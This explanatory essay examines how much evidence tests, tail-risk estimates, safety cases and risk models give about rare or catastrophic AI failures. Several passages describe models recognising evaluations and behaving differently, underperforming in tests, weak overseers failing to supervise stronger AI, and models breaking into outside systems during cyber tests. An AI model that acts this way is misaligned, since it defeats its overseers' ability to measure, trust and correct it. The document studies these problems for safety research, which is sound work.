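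Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a team's investigation would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's measure, that is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response provide about a harm rate of one in 1,000. A developer can estimate the team's detection rate by having the team investigate models already known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

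### Tasks with several steps

An AI agent acts on its own over many steps, for example to set up the servers it runs on. Agents rarely complete a whole dangerous task, so testers divide it into milestones, start the agent just before each one and count its successes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what testers can conclude from a clean record depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

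Suppose a task has four milestones, and each attempt at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Its chance of finishing within B attempts is about

B × p^4

If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is about

(B × p)^4 / 24

With p at one in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the second figure is about 40,000 times the first.

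The researchers applied their method to test results published in 2024, in which two Google models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

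These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues did not test this assumption, and it is false if successes share a cause. Suppose 1% of users provide a tool that makes every step succeed, and the agent always fails without it. Tests of two milestones would each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying these rates would give a one in 10,000 chance of passing both at the first try. The true chance is 1%, because the same users provide the tool for both milestones.

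### Estimating rates too low to observe

Developers can also estimate the rate of a behaviour before they have seen it happen. A prompt that has drawn only safe answers may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt in a test set, then extend the trend among the ten most dangerous prompts to a larger number of prompts.

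For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^-6 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and mostly measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

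The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that the trend continues. One unusual prompt among the ten can change the forecast considerably. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

Importance sampling instead uses an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from such a copy and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose a harmful answer has a one in 10,000 chance under the original and a one in ten chance under the copy,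 so its weight is 0.001. If it appears 100 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is

100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is correct. A thousand samples from the original would most likely have contained no harmful answer at all.

The researchers tested five fairly small models on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. For comparison, they drew 10,000 answers to each prompt from the original models. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. When the researchers took one answer per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only 1.6% of the prompts, but over 10,000 samples per prompt it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

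Importance sampling works well only if the copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Each estimate also covers only one prompt, and Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

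A third method, splitting, turns a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. The tester scores a set of cases by how close each comes to failure and keeps the closest tenth. Small changes to those cases produce a new set that is at least as close, and the tester again keeps the closest tenth. Five such steps reach an event with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, put the cost at about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for ordinary sampling.

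They first estimated how often small changes to an image would make a program misread a handwritten digit. A million trials per image gave an average rate of 0.403%. Their method was off by about 0.001 percentage points on average, while an older form of splitting gave an average rate of 0.96%.

They then estimated how often users would get a language model to break its safety rules, with an average error of 2.6%. But the figures they compared their estimates with were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the low error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The rare rates were also partly assumed, because the researchers multiplied the measured success rate of simulated attackers, typically 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000.

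Splitting depends on a score that tracks the real danger. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack, the error was about 42% until they recalibrated with labelled examples of the new style. Nobody can recalibrate this way for a kind of failure that has never occurred, because there are no examples to label.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate how often a model would give extremely long answers. They could only query the models, and made estimates with as few as 200 queries. Their prompts came from an artificial random process, so they offer the results for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

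### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

A claim of safety needs an upper bound on the true probability, but any of these estimates can be too low. Wang and colleagues prove a limit only on how far their method can overestimate. Under their assumptions, the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability, with 95% confidence. This doesn't rule out a true probability thousands of times higher than the estimate.

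Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word, so its possible answers form a branching tree. Their program searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the true chance is at least as high as the sum. The bound needs no confidence level because it is certain as long as the program labels the answers correctly.

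In one experiment, the search found harmful answers with a combined probability of about one in 1.7 million. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found none and gave a 95% upper bound of about 5%. The true probability could therefore lie anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe. To prove an upper bound of one in a million in the same way, Nazeri and colleagues would have to find harmless answers that make up 99.9999% of the total probability. The tree is far too large for that, and the result would still apply to only one prompt.

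### A billion queries a day

Suppose a developer has shown that a model's rate of some dangerous behaviour is below one in a million per query, and that people send the model a billion queries a day. The bound allows up to

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

cases a day, or 365,000 a year.

| Upper bound on the rate per query | Cases it allows at a billion queries a day | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence |
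|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 a day | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 1 a day | 3 billion |
| One in a trillion | 1 every 2.7 years | 3 trillion |

The rate would have to be about one in 7 trillion queries or lower for a 95% chance of a year without a case. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 21 trillion tests without a case, which is as many queries as the model receives in 58 years.

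### When tests differ from real use

Even 21 trillion clean tests would support the bound only if they resembled real queries. People who want harmful answers change their approach when it fails, so future prompts may be more dangerous than past ones. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The test prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

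Developers also update their models, which sometimes changes their reliability a lot. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right in 50% of the groups, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 74%. This update improved reliability, but results from an old version would be just as misleading if an update reduced it.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. Such recognition gives testers reason to doubt that their sample represents real use, although it does not prove that a model behaves better during tests.

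Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Only 30,000 of 3 million clean tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the 95% upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests gives a bound. In practice, testers don't know what share of tests the model has recognised, so they cannot correct the bound with any confidence.

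Trying the tests on a model already known to be dangerous would not fully solve this. Kaur points out that the tests will seem more effective than they are if the real model behaves differently under test. Tests based on realistic conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI estimates rates of bad behaviour from such conversations, but Eshra and colleagues note that this method also loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

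### Which harms the methods fit

Tests and tail estimates work best for harms that people can count, survive and correct, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud. A developer can rule out a rate of one in 1,000 by testing, use tail estimates for lower rates, and check those estimates against what happens after release. If the estimates were too low, the developer can still repair the model.

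Researchers tested their estimates against behaviour they could produce thousands of times, but nobody can test an estimate for a single terminal catastrophe that way. Splitting also needs partial failures that come progressively closer to the real one, and a terminal failure may have none.

Tests of a model's answers cannot measure how often dangerous answers lead to catastrophe, because that depends on what people do with the answers and on the obstacles they face. Suppose a model gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. If one in 10 million of them leads to a terminal outcome, the chance of ruin within a year is about 3.6%. If one in 10 billion does, the chance is about one in 27,000.

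## What would support a claim that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe?

Researchers have proposed two ways to connect tests of an AI model to the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Developers can write a safety case, which sets out the whole argument that the model is safe, or build a risk model that calculates how much harm to expect.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Since 2024, researchers have adapted them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies.

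*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about cyberattacks. The top claim is that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The first of two supporting sub-claims is that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. For example, testers may have given the model poor tools, so it failed at tasks it could have done with better ones.

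A developer can argue that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop a capable system from causing one, or that the system can be trusted not to try. The first, called an inability argument, becomes harder to make as models improve. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The other two arguments depend on how a model behaves, which is hard to establish if the model can recognise a test.

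Barrett and colleagues also tried to put a number on their confidence in a small fragment of the case. It had seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part, because

0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

If an assessor had 95% confidence in each of seven parts of a safety case, confidence in all seven together would be only 70%. A full safety case has many more parts. If it had 100, the assessor would need 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events.

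They suggest two ways to make a claim easier to support. The developer could give several different arguments for the same claim, though this helps much less if the arguments share an assumption. The developer could also make a weaker claim that includes a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of cyber misuse causing more than $10 billion of damage. That claim is easier to be confident in than one that rules out any risk, and people can compare it with a limit.

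Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts to make the probabilities reproducible. Other people can rerun such a panel more easily than one of human experts. But simulated experts that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case during design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They treat the model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its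 development.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template that Barrett and colleagues used, because its sub-claim about new kinds of attack cites evidence directly, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They fear that such documents will become "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision already made.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) think the traditional method is itself inadequate for AI because it relies on precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the supplier has changed the model, so the system the company assessed no longer exists. Lee and colleagues therefore propose templates that developers can update as they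 learn more.

The York engineers are right that a record of development decisions would strengthen these cases. For example, if a developer removed instructions for making pathogens from the training data, that would be evidence of safety independent of how the model behaves in a test. But airliners are also safe because the industry has spent decades learning from accidents, and frontier AI developers have no comparable history.

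### Calculating the expected harm

Whereas a safety case starts from a claim and looks for support, quantified risk modelling starts from a danger and traces the steps by which it could cause harm. In December 2025, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published a general method and applied it to cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysts choose a scenario, estimate the harm without AI, and then ask experts how much AI would change each factor. The experts base their answers on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For example, an expert might estimate how many more attacks would succeed if criminals had a model that could solve a particular hacking puzzle.

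Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. One covers gangs of about ten people who break into smaller companies, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Its estimates for attacks without AI are as follows.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | About 700 ransomware groups, narrowed down by size, target and method |
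| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | A compromise between calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | The chances of success at each step, multiplied together |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | $165,000 in ransom on average and $650,000 for recovery |

The expected damage is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $800,000 ≈ $102 million a year

The attackers' chance of success is low because they must complete many steps. The researchers give them a 65% chance of spreading through the company's network, a 90% chance of collecting its data, a 90% chance of keeping control of their software and an 80% chance of doing enough damage. On these estimates, the attackers would complete all four steps 42% of the time, and they must also complete several others.

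To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers had a language model play five different experts and asked it for a range for each factor instead of a single number. A computer then picked a value from each range, multiplied the values and repeated this 100,000 times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, carries the uncertainty in each factor through to the result.

| AI available to the attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
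|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve every task in the two benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the AI of late 2025, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. Nine human experts who assessed the same scenario expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times more. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks, were up to 70% lower.

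Some of the results are probably artifacts of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated experts who believed that AI would hinder skilled attackers. But those experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

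Researchers could check the ransomware model against actual ransom payments. The model implies that each gang collects about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $600 million across all gangs, which is not far from the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. Nobody can make this kind of check for a catastrophe that has never happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the loss of human control over AI is unprecedented, so the first estimates have to rely heavily on experts' judgement.

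The method also has weaknesses that matter most for extreme events. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling such risks separately. The method doesn't add the scenarios up into a total to compare with a limit. If models perform below their real ability in tests, the method will also understate the risk in every scenario. The researchers expect this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it.

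### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

The SaferAI team chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common in the past. They concede that AI might lead to new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent that attacks driverless cars with self-spreading software, but argue that these are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable for ordinary crime, but it offers little reassurance about catastrophe, because the worst events may have no precedent.

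*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to look for possible disasters. One team writes detailed stories about them, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each disaster is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. The teams are kept independent so that the people who invent a disaster do not also decide how probable it is.

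American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive, the time of day and the direction of the wind. These details let an insurer work out which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

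A single new scenario can greatly change the total expected loss. Suppose the known kinds of attack cost $100 million a year, and the writers think of one that would cost $1 trillion. If the underwriters give it a one in 1,000 chance per year, it adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, ten times as much as all the known attacks. If they give it a one in 100 chance, it adds $10 billion. The scenario makes people consider the event, but it provides little evidence about which probability is right.

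Carpenter and colleagues accept that people will still fail to imagine some events. They expect the process to curb both exaggerated fears and complacency, because a vague disaster may seem less likely once someone has to explain each step. Insurers would be less useful for human extinction, because they cannot price a loss that would leave nobody to pay or make a claim.

### What developers say

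Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. In February 2026 it described the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from a more capable model as still very low but higher than for previous models. By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1, it assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

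These ratings are verbal estimates. None is an upper bound, because "low" does not specify a maximum risk. The last rating works partly like a credence, because Anthropic raised it when it became less sure of its own assessment, which is consistent with the argument-failure formula. But one reader might take "low" to mean one in 100, and another might take it to mean one in a million. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the first reading implies 10,000 expected deaths and the second implies one.

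*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's 186-page report, reports that Anthropic also gave a worse rating to the risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons, after it found a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models. In both cases, the safety argument weakened while the rating was still "low" or "very low".

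By contrast, OpenAI said in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards anyway. This was a statement about evidence, followed by a judgement that the risk was acceptable with those safeguards. OpenAI's policy at the time defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not set a maximum acceptable probability for it.

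Other companies are no more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of 12 developers with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for unknown risks.

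The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. SaferAI also helped develop the standard. Still, companies could score much higher under it, since one that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median.

### What AI researchers believe

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, covering 2,778 people who had published in leading journals and conferences. Different groups answered different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

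| Cause in the question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 5% | 16% |
| Future advances in AI, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

The last answer is the highest, even though losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction. Either the groups happened to differ or the wording made people think of a danger they had not considered. The averages are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities.

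A 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Both exercises are now dated, because the models of 2026 can do far more than those the participants knew.

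These answers rule out one defence of advanced AI, that experts agree the risk is negligible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about how to manage these risks. But the forecasts do not establish how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody can check them and the forecasters may share the same mistakes. Nor do they show that a catastrophe is coming, since even the higher medians put the chance at 10% or less.

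The sceptical superforecasters' estimate is still far too high to support a claim of safety by the standards regulators use elsewhere. A 0.38% chance by 2100 is about one in 20,000 per year. Scaling up the British guideline for industrial accidents gave a limit of about one in 800 billion per year for a disaster that kills everyone. The superforecasters' estimate is about 40 million times higher, so a developer would have to show that it is too high by that factor or defend a far looser limit.

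### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very powerful AI. The name recalls Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test. Tegmark hoped that published calculations from several companies would push governments to agree on safety rules.

Tegmark put the figure at about 90%. He had studied part of the problem with Joshua Engels and colleagues. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) used four games to examine how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. When the skill gap was large enough for the stronger side to win about ten contests out of eleven, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in a debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three.

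Those experiments support concern about this kind of supervision, but they do not establish the 90%. Applying results from a game to the loss of human control requires assuming that companies will build such an AI, that they will have no better way to control it, and that one failure will be enough. The history behind the name is also a reason for caution, because Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made up his number. But Compton had a limit in mind before the test, which is the more useful part of his story. If companies publish a probability without a limit, people will have to argue afterwards about whether it is small enough.

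### Who has to prove what

European and Californian law require developers to explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe, but not to prove to a regulator that the risk is low. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and decide that the risks are acceptable before going ahead, but they set the criteria themselves. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

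Neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, and neither requires a regulator's approval before release, as laws on medicines do. The Californian approach also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the policies, including on decisions as important as pausing development.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that people should examine every claim of safety as if it were false, and demand stronger evidence where the possible harm is worse or harder to reverse. In a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside replication or audit of its main result. With so few papers, the true share could still be as high as 28%.

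Navaie does not want a numerical limit such as aviation's one in a billion, because AI has no comparable accident records, well-defined failures or stable conditions, and thinks any probability of catastrophe would look more precise than the evidence allows. The SaferAI researchers reply that numbers show exactly where experts disagree, and that a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage is easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" increase. A range as wide as $9 million to $1.7 billion does show which estimates need better evidence, though it cannot show that a risk is below a limit. Anyone who approves a release is treating the risk as small enough, whether or not they write down a number.

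Demanding more proof can also lead to deaths by delaying a useful system. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. Waiting a year for more safety work would then mean about a million more deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a one in 8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could not justify the wait even if the work removed the risk entirely. The specialists in the tournament put it at 3%, and at that level a year's work would only have to remove one part in 240 of the risk. But if a less careful rival released a similar system in the meantime, the delay might not reduce the risk at all.
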